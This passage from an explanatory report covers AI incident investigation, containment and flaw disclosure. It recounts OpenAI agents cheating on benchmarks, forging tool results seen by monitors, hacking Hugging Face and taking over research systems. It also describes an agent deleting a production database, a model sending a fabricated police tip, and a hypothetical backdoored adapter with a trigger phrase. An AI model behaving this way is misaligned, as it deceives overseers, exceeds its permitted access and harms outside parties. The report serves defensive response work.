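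OpenAI's August report still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Greenblatt notes that the outside team hadn't seen that report before publication, so the two accounts appeared on the same day without anyone reconciling them. The outside team's account is more convincing because it explains why the agents attacked Hugging Face at least a day and a half after learning how to produce the flags.

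OpenAI has stronger evidence about why the agents began to cheat. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, and many of these may be impossible. These 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Per task, they came up about 47 times as often as the others. Agents were also more likely to join the message board when OpenAI let them work longer.

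OpenAI then searched its training records and found that cheating had become more common during the training runs that led to the main model. In some cases training had rewarded it. This could explain where the behaviour came from, but no outsider has checked it, because the agreement with the outside team excluded training.

### When the trouble began

iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* observes that the August reports moved the origin of the incident back to May, seven weeks before the break-in. Here too the evidence comes from OpenAI alone. The outside team saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the compromised service with a fresh copy.

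OpenAI told the team that this replacement had erased the earlier messages. But OpenAI's report quotes a message from May and says the company had saved the old service's storage on 5 July. Both statements may be correct, since the messages could have disappeared from the new service while a copy survived in storage. If OpenAI still has that copy, an outside investigator could use it to test the dates.

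The reports also differ on a smaller point about the morning of 10 July. OpenAI counts 14 valid Hugging Face credentials that an agent found and shared, while Greenblatt and the METR researchers mention two. Neither report explains the difference. It hardly affects the overall account, but Hugging Face would need the right number to know whether it had replaced every exposed credential.

### Disputes over the evidence

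A forum post, *The agents used better integrity primitives*, argues that nobody can verify the evidence behind either August report. OpenAI selected the transcripts and stated that it hadn't removed anything from them. It copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator access to systems running the service that hosted it. The outside team thinks it unlikely that agents changed the messages in any way that matters, but can't rule it out.

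The post also disputes OpenAI's statement that none of the tampering it had observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. At least 96 of the transcripts that the outside team read, or about 7%, contained false tool results, and the post concludes that OpenAI's statement "has been proved false". That conclusion is too strong, because the logging system may have accurately recorded results that were already false when it received them. OpenAI's statement would then be true in a narrow sense, though anyone reading the transcript would still be misled. All the cases the team found were small, obvious tests, and the team acknowledges that it may have missed subtler ones.

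The post recommends that software beyond the agents' reach should sign and timestamp each tool call as it happens. Even then, an investigator would need to confirm that the signed result came from the right tool.

Other critics focused on how much control OpenAI had over the investigation. In the forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, one commenter objected that the investigators couldn't examine the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's own systems or ask whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. Another argued that the report wasn't independent, because OpenAI could remove material from it and refuse to invite the same investigators next time. That commenter wanted a neutral body to have the kind of access the NTSB has after a crash. A third defended OpenAI, pointing out that it had let the investigators come back twice for more data.

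Greenblatt and the METR researchers took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models. However, they write that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their decisions during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and state that OpenAI removed nothing important to them beyond what the report marks.

OpenAI said most of the marked removals were to protect its intellectual property. It let the team quote 30 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, out of more than 100 in the private version. Readers have only paraphrases of the rest, and the investigators admit they were sometimes unsure what the original meant. They added some examples after leaving the premises, when they could no longer check them against the transcripts. An opposing expert would have even less to work with, because OpenAI still holds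 the transcripts.

OpenAI's report covers some of what the critics wanted to know, including the signs in May, the takeover of its research systems and the role of training. But it doesn't identify which findings CrowdStrike confirmed or give a reason for the advice on 27 June that the test could continue. According to the report, OpenAI is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

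## How a response team contains an AI incident and restores the system

Investigators may need weeks to explain an AI incident, but the response team has to act within minutes or hours. At the advice firm, it must stop the assistant from moving money before anyone knows whether the cause is a poisoned model, a false document or a thief. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) therefore recommends that, before it goes into use, every AI system have a short-term containment plan that sets out what to do while the cause of an incident is unknown. Brennen works for In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies.

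The standard US manual for response teams is NIST's SP 800-61, which dates from 2004. Its older versions described four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity (NIST, 2026). The third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61r3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, April 2025), replaced these with the six functions of NIST's general cybersecurity framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. It makes incident response part of an organisation's everyday risk management.

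Two newer documents deal specifically with AI: the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) and a set of ten voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026. The practices use the term "super intelligence" for AI because a recent executive order requires it, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

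| | SP 800-61r3 | Coalition for Secure AI framework | October 2026 practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Any organisation's response team | Organisations that build or run language models, retrieval systems and agents | Mainly organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents |
| Incidents covered | Cybersecurity incidents | Mostly attacks on AI systems, with some failures such as bias | Control incidents and near misses |
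| Form | Recommendations under six functions | Tables of steps, a chart of roles and sample playbooks | Ten practices in five stages |

The coalition maps its advice onto the six functions, but its detailed workflow still follows the four older phases. The difference matters little to a response team because the tasks are much the same.

### Deciding whether it is an incident, and who may act

The firm's first warning would probably be complaints from clients about bad advice. Under the definition CISA used for an exercise described by SecurityWeek, these might not count as an incident until someone found signs of tampering. That definition requires a threat to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information, serious enough to disrupt the system's behaviour and need intervention.

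Brennen defines an AI incident as any undesirable or unexpected behaviour by an AI system that causes immediate or potential harm to people or property, whether or not anyone intended it. In a collection of 169 publicly reported incidents from 1988 to 2021, 95% involved no attacker. The collection predates today's agents, and companies may have kept some attacks quiet. Still, it supports opening a case on the basis of harm, without waiting for evidence of an attack.

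A broad definition of an incident can also give a team more cases than it can handle. The Coalition for Secure AI lists "rogue agentic AI" as an incident type, with the example of an agent that closes a curtain when a user says "thanks". The team therefore has to rank its cases, and the coalition suggests doing so by the users and data affected, the damage to the business and the legal exposure. The advice firm should rank one unauthorised transaction above a hundred odd answers, because the assistant may still be able to make another transaction.

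The coalition's sample chart of roles gives an incident commander the final say on declaring an incident and taking a model offline. AI engineers carry out both decisions and run the technical investigation. Lawyers advise before the model goes offline and have the final say on public statements. In TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era*, the Gartner analyst Craig Porter recommends also involving the owners of the model and of the business process it supports. The coalition's chart omits the process owners, who know what will stop working if the model goes offline.

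Because the firm rents its model, it can switch off its assistant but not the model. The coalition makes suppliers responsible for the model and the servers it runs on, and makes customers responsible for their prompts, documents, filters and monitoring. Before an incident, the firm should therefore know whom to call at the supplier and what that person is authorized to do.

### Stopping the harm without destroying the evidence

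Containing an AI incident can do more damage than the attack. Saul (2026) reports in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* that Amazon Web Services customers often improvise containment during an incident. Killing an agent halfway through a task can leave corrupted data in other systems, rolling back a model can break the services that depend on it, and isolating a retrieval store can take a whole product offline. Saul recommends preparing a decision tree for each component that lists the available options, the impact of each on the business, and who may accept that impact.

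Switching a system off also destroys the most short-lived evidence. The Coalition for Secure AI tells teams to make forensic copies before containment, but a team can't spend an hour copying a retrieval store while an agent is sending clients' money away. It can resolve most of this conflict by freezing the agent first:

1. Pause the agent's machine without switching it off, so that the agent stops acting but the contents of memory survive. If nobody can do this within seconds, block the agent's payments and network traffic instead.
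2. Save a list of the agent's credentials, open sessions and permissions, then revoke them.
3. Suspend automatic deletion of logs, and ask the supplier to keep its own logs and the model version in use.
4. Copy the machine's memory, followed by the logs that expire soonest, the agent's stored notes and the retrieval store.
5. Only then shut down the machine, reset the agent's memory or change the model.

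Two people can work on the second and third steps at the same time. They should record the time of each action, or an expert who reads the logs later may mistake it for the attacker's.

The response team pauses the agent before revoking its credentials because a running agent may react badly when a service rejects them. In May, an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and responded by deleting a production database and its backups, according to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*. The company's chief executive blamed a blanket permission to run deletion commands. A team that revokes credentials one by one while an agent is still working could create similar conditions.

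Pausing the system won't stop a payment that has already been sent. Only the bank can stop it. A request in progress on the supplier's servers will probably time out. If people are in physical danger, the team should use whatever stops the system fastest and accept the loss of evidence.

The coalition recommends different containment measures for different kinds of system. The last column below adds the evidence that each measure puts at risk.

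| System | Recommended containment | What to copy first |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | Check inputs, filter outputs, lower the temperature | Original settings and unfiltered outputs |
| Model with memory | Isolate sessions, reset memory, purge conversation history | Memory and conversation history |
| Model with a retrieval store | Quarantine the data source, check retrieved passages | The store and its search settings |
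| Agent | Disable tools, tighten permissions | Permissions, open sessions and unfinished tasks |

Lowering the temperature won't help if the harmful answer is the most likely one. With a well-trained backdoor, it could make the model give that answer more consistently.

Sometimes a team has a reason to let an incident continue, for example to learn which account an attacker is using. Brennen wants organisations to have a policy on when to watch and when to intervene. The advice firm could hardly justify watching while its clients lose money, but it could observe a copy of the assistant connected to a dummy payment service.

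In the October practices, the agencies recommend that operators automatically shut down affected agents and pause similar ones, according to National Law Review. They also want shutdown policies for cases where the monitoring fails or someone tampers with it, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports. Speed matters because an agent can do a great deal before a person reads the alert. But with automatic shutdown, each false alarm causes an interruption, with the side effects that Saul describes. Where the risk allows, the automatic step should therefore be a pause, because the team can reverse it.

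### Revoking an agent's permissions

Disconnecting a machine may stop a program that runs only there. But an agent's software may run on one server and its model on another, while it acts in a payment service, an email system and a client database. These services accept requests from anyone with a valid key or token. If the agent passed its token to a helper agent, or a thief copied it, disconnecting the original server won't stop the helper or the thief from using it.

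According to ExecutiveGov, participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop raised this problem and called for "authorization-scoped containment", which limits what an agent is allowed to do wherever it runs.

The team first disables the agent's account. It must also cancel the tokens that services have already issued, because some remain valid after the account is disabled. It then replaces every password and key that the agent could read, including those it apparently never used, since the logs may be incomplete. Finally, it tries the old credentials from a safe machine to confirm that each service rejects them, and checks the services' logs for any successful use of those credentials after they were revoked.

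Revoking an AI system's credentials is difficult without an inventory of them. Saul notes that the accounts, keys and tokens that AI systems create never appear in response teams' lists of assets. A team may then not know what a credential gives access to or which part of the business will stop if they revoke it. If 12 of the firm's agents share one account, revoking it stops all 12. Saul recommends that each credential have a human owner and a tested procedure for revoking it.

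An agent may also have left itself, or others, a way back in. The TechRadar article by a Mitiga executive recommends searching for newly authorised apps, published software packages, code changes, automatic messages to outside addresses and notes for other agents. The team should also cancel scheduled tasks, because one the agent set up earlier might restart it with a new token.

### A playbook worked through

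The coalition's sample playbooks use CACAO, a standard format for response steps that people or software can carry out. Its playbook for prompt injection has four stages:

1. Software scans the user's message, the retrieved documents and the agent's configuration for known attack wording. If it finds none, the playbook ends.
2. If it finds a match, the team determines where the instruction came from.
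3. If it came from the user, the team suspends the session and a person reviews it. If it came from a web page or document, the team filters or removes that text. If it was in the agent's configuration, the team takes the agent offline.
4. The team alerts the security operations centre, sends it the trace and records the incident.

Suppose the firm follows this playbook after its agent obeys hidden text on a fund's web page and sends a client list to an outsider. Because the text came from a web page, the team filters that page. This may stop the agent from following the same text again, but the outsider already has the list. The playbook has no steps for revoking the agent's credentials, finding out what it sent or telling the clients. It also leaves out copying the evidence, although the coalition's general advice is to do that before containment. If the hidden text had used unfamiliar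 wording, the playbook would have ended at the first stage.

A second playbook, for attacks on an agent's memory, is more thorough. The team isolates the session and sends analysts a snapshot of the memory. They compare the suspicious entry with earlier harmless ones, then delete or relabel it, and reset or retrain the agent if the entry affected its planning. The firm would need this playbook too, because its agent may have saved the page's instruction in its memory.

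Software that enforces the CACAO standard would probably reject the prompt-injection playbook, because the playbook uses a step type ("decision") and a playbook type ("incident-response") that are missing from the coalition's own lists of CACAO types. A response team should treat the playbook as a draft to complete and test.

### Repairing a compromised model

If a false document caused the incident, the team deletes it from the retrieval store and rebuilds the embeddings. A compromised model is harder to repair, and each way of repairing it has different drawbacks.

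| Option | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back to an earlier version | Usually the fastest and cheapest option, but later improvements are lost | The earlier version may have the same fault, or connected services may no longer work with it |
| Filter inputs or outputs | Little computing, but continuing maintenance and some blocked harmless requests | The backdoor remains, and a reworded trigger or answer may get through |
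| Retrain without the bad data | Computing time, a review of the data and a full set of new tests; far more for training from scratch than for fine-tuning | Any poison the team missed may restore the backdoor |
| Replace with a different model | A new contract or licence, rewritten instructions and a full set of new tests | The new model may have faults of its own, and a poisoned document would still affect it |

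These options work best in sequence. The advice firm, for example, could block the fraudulent product and all payments on the first day. The supplier could then restore its March model, if it passes the tests, and later repeat the April fine-tuning without the poisoned examples. If the supplier refuses to cooperate, the firm can only keep its filters, switch to another version that the supplier offers, or find a new supplier.

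Whichever option the supplier chooses, it should keep the compromised model in secure storage, because investigators may still need to examine it. It should also keep clean versions where no agent can delete them. PocketOS lost its backups along with its database because the agent could delete both.

When an incident happens during training, the agencies advise laboratories to avoid recovering in a way that reinforces the behaviour behind it or makes later misbehaviour harder to detect, according to National Law Review. For example, if a laboratory penalises a model each time a monitor catches it cheating, the model could learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses instead of learning to stop.

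The Coalition for Secure AI suggests using material from incidents in later training, without a similar warning. This could teach the model to avoid the behaviour or merely to hide it, so a laboratory should set aside some of the material to test which has happened. It should also keep at least one monitor out of training.

### Checking the repair and restarting

A few clean runs after a restart are weak evidence that a fault has been fixed. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes a July test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards, so this isn't a failure rate for ordinary products. If a laboratory had a fault that appeared equally often and did nothing to fix it, the chance that 20 further runs would all be clean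 would be (112/122)²⁰, or 18%. The laboratory would need 36 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%.

The article argues that an organisation should have to show that it withdrew the agent's access, inspected the environment, reproduced the original failure where this was safe, and tested the new controls against a comparable challenge. Reproducing the failure is particularly useful because, if the team can't make the old system fail in its test environment, the repaired system may pass there only because the test lacks whatever caused the incident.

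In the October practices, the agencies similarly recommend replaying the recorded sequence of the agent's actions to see whether the strengthened controls would have caught it. They also advise operators to rebuild from verified copies of the weights, software and tool settings, and to confirm that the monitors, logs, network restrictions, permissions and shutdown mechanisms work before any agent restarts.

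A replay tests only one route, though, and an agent may find another. The advice firm should reword the clients' questions, change the order of the documents and try other ways of requesting a payment, all with dummy tools. It should also test ordinary questions, because a repair that removes the fraudulent recommendation could make the rest of the advice worse. Even if the supplier made the repair, the firm should run its own tests, as the Mitiga executive advises in TechRadar.

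The coalition recommends restoring a system in phases, with closer monitoring and management approval at the main steps. The assistant could answer factual questions first, recommend products a week later, and make payments on its own only after a period in which a person approved each one. The agencies want operators to record the decision to restart and the remaining risk. If the fault returned, the record would show who had accepted that risk.

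The coalition also advises reviewing the incident within one to two weeks of resolving it and focusing on weaknesses in the system instead of blame. An AI incident may still be unexplained by then, but the team can review how quickly it noticed and contained the problem, and meet again when the investigators have finished.

### The organisations that agents reach

In TechRadar, the Mitiga executive mainly objects that the October practices address laboratories and neglect the organisations their agents reach. According to the article, between July and October 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents in training or evaluation. About half affected outside parties, none of which was training or evaluating an agent at the time. Mitiga is a security vendor and stands to gain if companies spend more on protecting themselves, so the objection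 needs checking against the text of the practices.

According to the article, the document names only organisations that train or evaluate agents as its audience. But the article also quotes the document's statement that the practices "may also apply to deployers". Including deployers doesn't help a victim such as Hugging Face, which was not deploying OpenAI's agents either.

The charge of neglect is weaker when applied to warning victims. Under the practices, laboratories should notify every party whose systems their agents compromised or exploited, even if it wasn't the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with its responders. Both would have helped Hugging Face on 13 July. However, the practices are voluntary, and National Law Review's summary includes no deadline for the notice. According to the TechRadar article, Anthropic took 72 days to discover that one of its models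 had sent a fabricated tip to the police in Philadelphia. A warning that late may reach a victim after the victim's logs have expired.

The objection is strongest on monitoring. National Law Review confirms that the practices list four layers to monitor: the model, the software that runs it, the host computer and the network. The list omits the accounts and tokens an agent uses to act in other companies' systems, although the agencies do advise limiting agents' access and revoking credentials after an incident.

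The article also objects that laboratories need only revoke credentials "under the organization's control". This wording mostly reflects what a laboratory can do, because it can't cancel a token that another company issued. The victim has to cancel those tokens, so the victim needs to know quickly which ones the agent used.

The definition of a control incident excludes actions caused by prompt injection or a backdoored model, which has also drawn complaints. Those are attacks, and SP 800-61r3 already covers cybersecurity incidents. The exclusion could still cause delay if neither the victim nor the laboratory knows which guidance applies until the laboratory determines the cause.

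Potential victims can prepare without waiting for new guidance. They can use a checklist from the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, to see whether their response plans cover a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what they owe their customers.

### Gaps that NIST's workshop identified

NIST's report on its May workshop, which more than 400 people attended, acknowledges that response procedures designed for conventional software may "fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Besides the difficulty of containing agents that use many services, participants identified several gaps:

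- Ordinary security monitoring may miss prompt injections, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by agents.
- Responders may be unable to reproduce an incident because the system's outputs vary.
- Vendors may hold the records and the means of repair, while customers lack contracts that entitle them to either.
- Organisations have no consistent terms for classifying incidents and no common format for documenting them.
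- Prompts and tool records that investigators need may contain sensitive information that the organisation has to protect.
- Automated attacks and agent failures may develop faster than people can respond.

The advice firm could address the contract gap itself. ExecutiveGov reports that participants wanted contracts to include audit rights, prompt notice of incidents and commitments to preserve evidence. A small firm may lack the bargaining power to get these terms from a large supplier. Participants also warned that government and corporate procurement channels may limit access to information during an incident.

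NIST plans to update SP 800-61 for AI, possibly with a separate part for misuse and malfunction, but has set no deadlines. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, asks which example incidents should motivate the new guidance and whether it should cover attacks in which only the attacker uses AI. Until NIST decides the scope, a team whose AI assistant has harmed clients without an attack will have to adapt procedures designed mainly for attacks.

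## How reports and threat information are written and passed on

A response team can contain an incident on its own systems, but other organisations may be running the same compromised component. Suppose a researcher tests an adapter from a public model repository, where it has 4,100 downloads and its uploader says it improves financial summaries. With the adapter loaded, a popular language model behaves normally until a user's message contains a certain phrase, and then it recommends a fraudulent fund.

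The researcher has no way to contact them all, and posting the phrase online would let anyone exploit it. Software security dealt with this problem long ago through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The person who finds a flaw privately tells those who can fix it, gives them a limited time to do so, and then publishes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon has taken reports and coordinated fixes between vendors since 1988. Researchers traditionally withheld a finding from the public for a few months, but could still tell other affected parties privately.

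### Sending the report

The researcher first has to decide where to send the report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and found that many AI researchers didn't know which systems existed or which one suited a particular flaw. Only three of the 12 accepted anonymous reports. The forms ranged from seven fields on one of OpenAI's to 53 on MITRE's. The paper also found little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

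Researchers at MIT, Northeastern, Harvard and Hugging Face led the work on FLARE-AI, an attempt to replace many reporting forms with one. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and released a public demo on 1 July 2026.

| Recipient | What it accepts | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
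| CISA | Security incidents | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents | 15 | 53 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| FLARE-AI | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

On FLARE-AI, the reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material can be a crime even when it is kept as evidence, so the site directs anyone reporting it to the proper authorities instead. The answers to the other two questions determine which further questions appear.

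Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version, how the user accessed it and where the user was, because one model may be available through many products. Most existing forms collect only the model's name. Recipients also want to know whether the reporter has already published the flaw or is about to, but only the CERT/CC and Google forms covered this.

The finished report is in JSON-LD, a format that software can read and sort. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the reporter's answers, and the reporter decides which of them to send the report to. By default, the site doesn't store reports, partly because a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

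Longpre and colleagues describe a choice of dozens of recipients, but Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) acknowledged at launch, in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, that the demo delivered reports to only a few organisations. They gave no figures on use. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, which helped the developers fix confusing questions. Whether the tool increases reporting or speeds up repairs has yet to be studied.

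The design also does not fully cover cases like the adapter, since Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the problem of flaws that spread through fine-tuning, shared training data or connections between products. The researcher should therefore name the repository, the base model and any known products that include the adapter, and check that every affected company is on the list of recipients.

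### Confirming the flaw and giving it a number

One place FLARE-AI can send reports is VINCE, the online platform where CERT/CC handles vulnerability cases with reporters and vendors. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, staff from CERT/CC and the university's AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) review each report sent this way. If a report warrants action, they arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and companies that build on their products.

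To confirm the report, a reviewer could run the base model with and without the adapter, and with and without the phrase. If the model recommended the fund in 41 of 50 runs with both, and in none of 50 runs for each of the other three combinations, that would be strong evidence that the adapter and the phrase together cause the behaviour. The reviewer should also scan the file for ordinary malicious code before loading it.

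Confirmed software flaws usually get a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier so that everyone can refer to a flaw by the same name. Each identifier contains a year and a number. Authorised organisations issue identifiers for the products they cover, and MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, handles disputes.

The CVE system is poorly suited to flaws in a model's learned behaviour. A CVE entry normally helps defenders identify which versions of a product are affected and which one is fixed. Longpre and colleagues point out that a model's behaviour is probabilistic, so there may be no clear line between a vulnerable model and a safe one. Users of a hosted model often can't see its version, and once the supplier has changed the model, nobody outside the company can reproduce the flaw. It is also unclear whether a prompt that works against a dozen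 companies' models counts as one flaw or twelve.

Longpre and colleagues write that the CVE system has recorded only two flaws related to machine learning, citing entries from 2020 and 2023. They must be using a narrow definition, because flaws in AI software, such as a library that loads model files, get CVE numbers just as flaws in other software do.

The adapter is easier to identify than a hosted model because it is a fixed file. But it is more like malware than a product flaw, so users need to remove it rather than wait for a patch. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads AISIRT, expects her institute to issue CVE identifiers and public vulnerability notes for flaws reported through FLARE-AI. For the adapter, a note with the file's details would probably help more than a CVE identifier.

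Coordinators also have a growing number of other reports to check. In August 2026, CISA and the US Treasury launched software called Gold Eagle to validate incoming reports and remove duplicates before cases open in VINCE, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* covers software vulnerabilities that AI has discovered. A backdoored adapter is a different kind of problem, but the same coordinators may have to divide their time between both kinds of report.

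### Telling the affected companies

The response team should notify the repository first because it can stop further downloads. Before removing the adapter from public view, the repository should save the file, its earlier versions, the upload records and any list of accounts that downloaded it. The team should then notify the base model's developer and any company that included the adapter in a product.

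People who find a flaw in an AI model aren't always free to tell every company it affects. Barton-Cooper and Gleave examined how companies handle jailbreaks, which are prompts or techniques that get a model past its safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but participants must sign broad confidentiality agreements. The agreements don't clearly allow a participant to warn a second company whose model has the same weakness, and Anthropic's covers even resolved flaws. Several other developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a serious jailbreak in October 2025 and received only an automated reply.

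Anthropic has a more open programme for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Anyone can report one without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected vendors, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want other companies to copy it. They have personal experience of the problem and a stake in it, since Gleave runs a non-profit that tests models for developers. But they are right that a reporter should check a programme's terms before submitting anything, to see whether they allow warnings to others.

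They also object that developers judge the severity of jailbreaks themselves, often using unpublished criteria. A notice that only calls the adapter "high severity" could therefore mean different things to different recipients. The researcher should describe what the model did, how often, and what an attacker could gain.

### Warning other defenders

Once the repository has acted, the coordinator can warn organisations that may have downloaded the adapter. Response teams use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels maintained by FIRST, to tell recipients how widely they may share a message.

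| Label | Who may receive the information | Use in the adapter case |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients | The trigger phrase, for named investigators |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | Details of a company's affected product |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus clients who need to know | A warning that response teams can act on |
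| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | A warning to a whole industry |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | The public advisory |

TLP labels are a convention and don't encrypt anything, so they depend on trust. A TLP:GREEN warning may reach thousands of people, so the sender should assume it could leak.

If the warning is an email, somebody at each organisation has to copy the file's hash into a search tool. STIX, a standard format for threat information, lets software do this. A STIX indicator can specify a file's hash, the date from which the indicator applies, the sender's confidence, and the TLP label. STIX has standard ways to describe files, network addresses and user accounts, but not a model's learned behaviour. A team must describe that in ordinary text or agree on an extension with its recipients.

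MITRE's ATLAS catalogue gives defenders common names for attacks on AI systems. It lists attackers' goals and techniques, each with an identifier, along with examples and ways to reduce the risk. The adapter would come under "AI Supply Chain Compromise" (AML.T0010). A team can use this label to count similar cases or find advice, but not to check whether it has the bad file.

ATLAS also has an incident-sharing scheme, which uses the 53-field form. According to Longpre and colleagues' comparison, MITRE shares what it receives with other organisations but doesn't publish it. The scheme mainly concerns attacks, so a control incident with no attacker may not fit.

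### The US government's playbook

In January 2025 CISA published an AI cybersecurity playbook through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with companies and other governments. According to CISA, about 150 specialists from government, industry and other countries contributed through two exercises, hosted by Microsoft and Scale AI. The playbook guides partners on what to share about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, and explains what CISA may do with a submission. Sharing is voluntary, and the playbook doesn't commit CISA to any of these actions.

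There is only indirect evidence about whether the playbook is still in use. CISA promised regular updates, but Longpre and colleagues still cited the January 2025 version in 2026. In February 2026, CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same* reported that CISA had lost about a third of its staff and effectively closed a division that worked with businesses and other governments. Some organisations that used to ask the agency for help were looking elsewhere.

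CISA has since started to rebuild. MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* reported in November 2026 that the agency had added more than 200 staff and expected to hire over 400 more, but still had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025. Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out of US critical* (2026) reported that a new strategy calls for a review of CISA's core services. The 2015 law behind the playbook's protections for those who share information was close to expiring in November, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears* (2026).

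The playbook may therefore still exist but lack the staff to carry it out. A company could still use it to prepare a report, but should confirm that someone at CISA has received the report and also send it to CERT/CC.

### Which indicators work for AI

An indicator of compromise is useful if another team can check it quickly with few false alarms. Several ordinary kinds of indicator work well for AI systems, but those specific to models are harder to use.

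| Sign | How another team can check it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Package or adapter name | Search download and installation records | The attacker uploads it again under a new name |
| File hash | Compare it with stored files | Converting the file or merging it into a model changes the hash |
| Network address or account | Search network and access logs | The attacker moves, or innocent people share the address |
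| Planted text | Search documents, saved web pages and retrieval stores | The attacker rewords it |
| Trigger phrase | Search stored prompts and test the model | Other phrases may also work |
| Behaviour | Run the model many times | Settings or versions differ, or the behaviour has a harmless cause |
| Jailbreak prompt | Try it on the team's own model | A paraphrase may work even if the original doesn't |

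Names are most useful together with hashes, because a malicious package can have the same name as a genuine one, as in the PyTorch case. Addresses can be very useful when several match, as they did when Hugging Face and OpenAI compared a server name and a storage account.

A company can merge an adapter into a base model by adding the adapter's weights to the base model's and saving the result as a single new file. The merged model keeps the bad behaviour, but no file on the company's servers has the adapter's hash. To check whether it used the adapter, the company would have to search its build records or test the merged model.

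A behaviour is easier to share as a test than as a description. A recipient told only that a model "recommends a fraudulent fund" has to guess the prompt. A set of prompts, with instructions on how often to run them, lets the recipient compare results with the sender's. The comparison requires the same base model and similar settings, and a clean result applies only to the tested phrase.

A jailbreak report is more useful if it includes several examples of the same technique. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that some defences can learn to block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Searching logs for one exact prompt would miss anyone who had changed a few words.

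### A record another team could use

A recipient should be able to tell within minutes whether the warning applies to them and what to do next. The following record is an invented example for response teams. A real one would give the full 64-character hash and working contact details.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Tampered adapter makes a model recommend "Example Growth Fund" |
| Record and version | EX-2026-014, version 2, 12 August 2026 |
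| Sharing limit | TLP:AMBER |
| File | "summary-adapter" from the account "example-finance"; SHA-256 hash attached |
| Available for download | 3 June to 11 August 2026 |
| Base model | Example-7B, version 1.2 |
| What happens | With a trigger phrase, the model recommended the fund in 41 of 50 runs. It never did so without the phrase (50 runs) or without the adapter (100 runs) |
| Confidence | High that the adapter causes this; a second team reproduced it on 12 August |
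| How to check | Search download records for the account and adapter names, and stored files for the hash. Check build records for merged copies. Search saved answers for the fund's name |
| If you find it | Pause the affected system. Save the file, logs and model version, then restore a version that predates the adapter. Check for payments to the fund |
| What is unknown | Who uploaded the adapter, whether other phrases work, and whether other files from the account are safe |
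| Withheld | The trigger phrase; ask the contact if you find the file |
| ATLAS technique | AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010) |
| Publication | Advisory planned for 19 August; please don't publish before then |
| Contact and next update | Duty desk at the coordinating team; next update on 14 August |

The dates let a company that last downloaded an adapter in May rule itself out quickly. Listing the unknowns keeps recipients from assuming that every other file from the account is safe. A team that receives the record from two partners can use the version number to see which copy is newer.

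Recipients can also challenge the counts in the record. If another team gets no recommendations in 50 runs with the file and the phrase, it should report that result, because the first team may have named the wrong base model or left out a setting.

### How much to publish, and when

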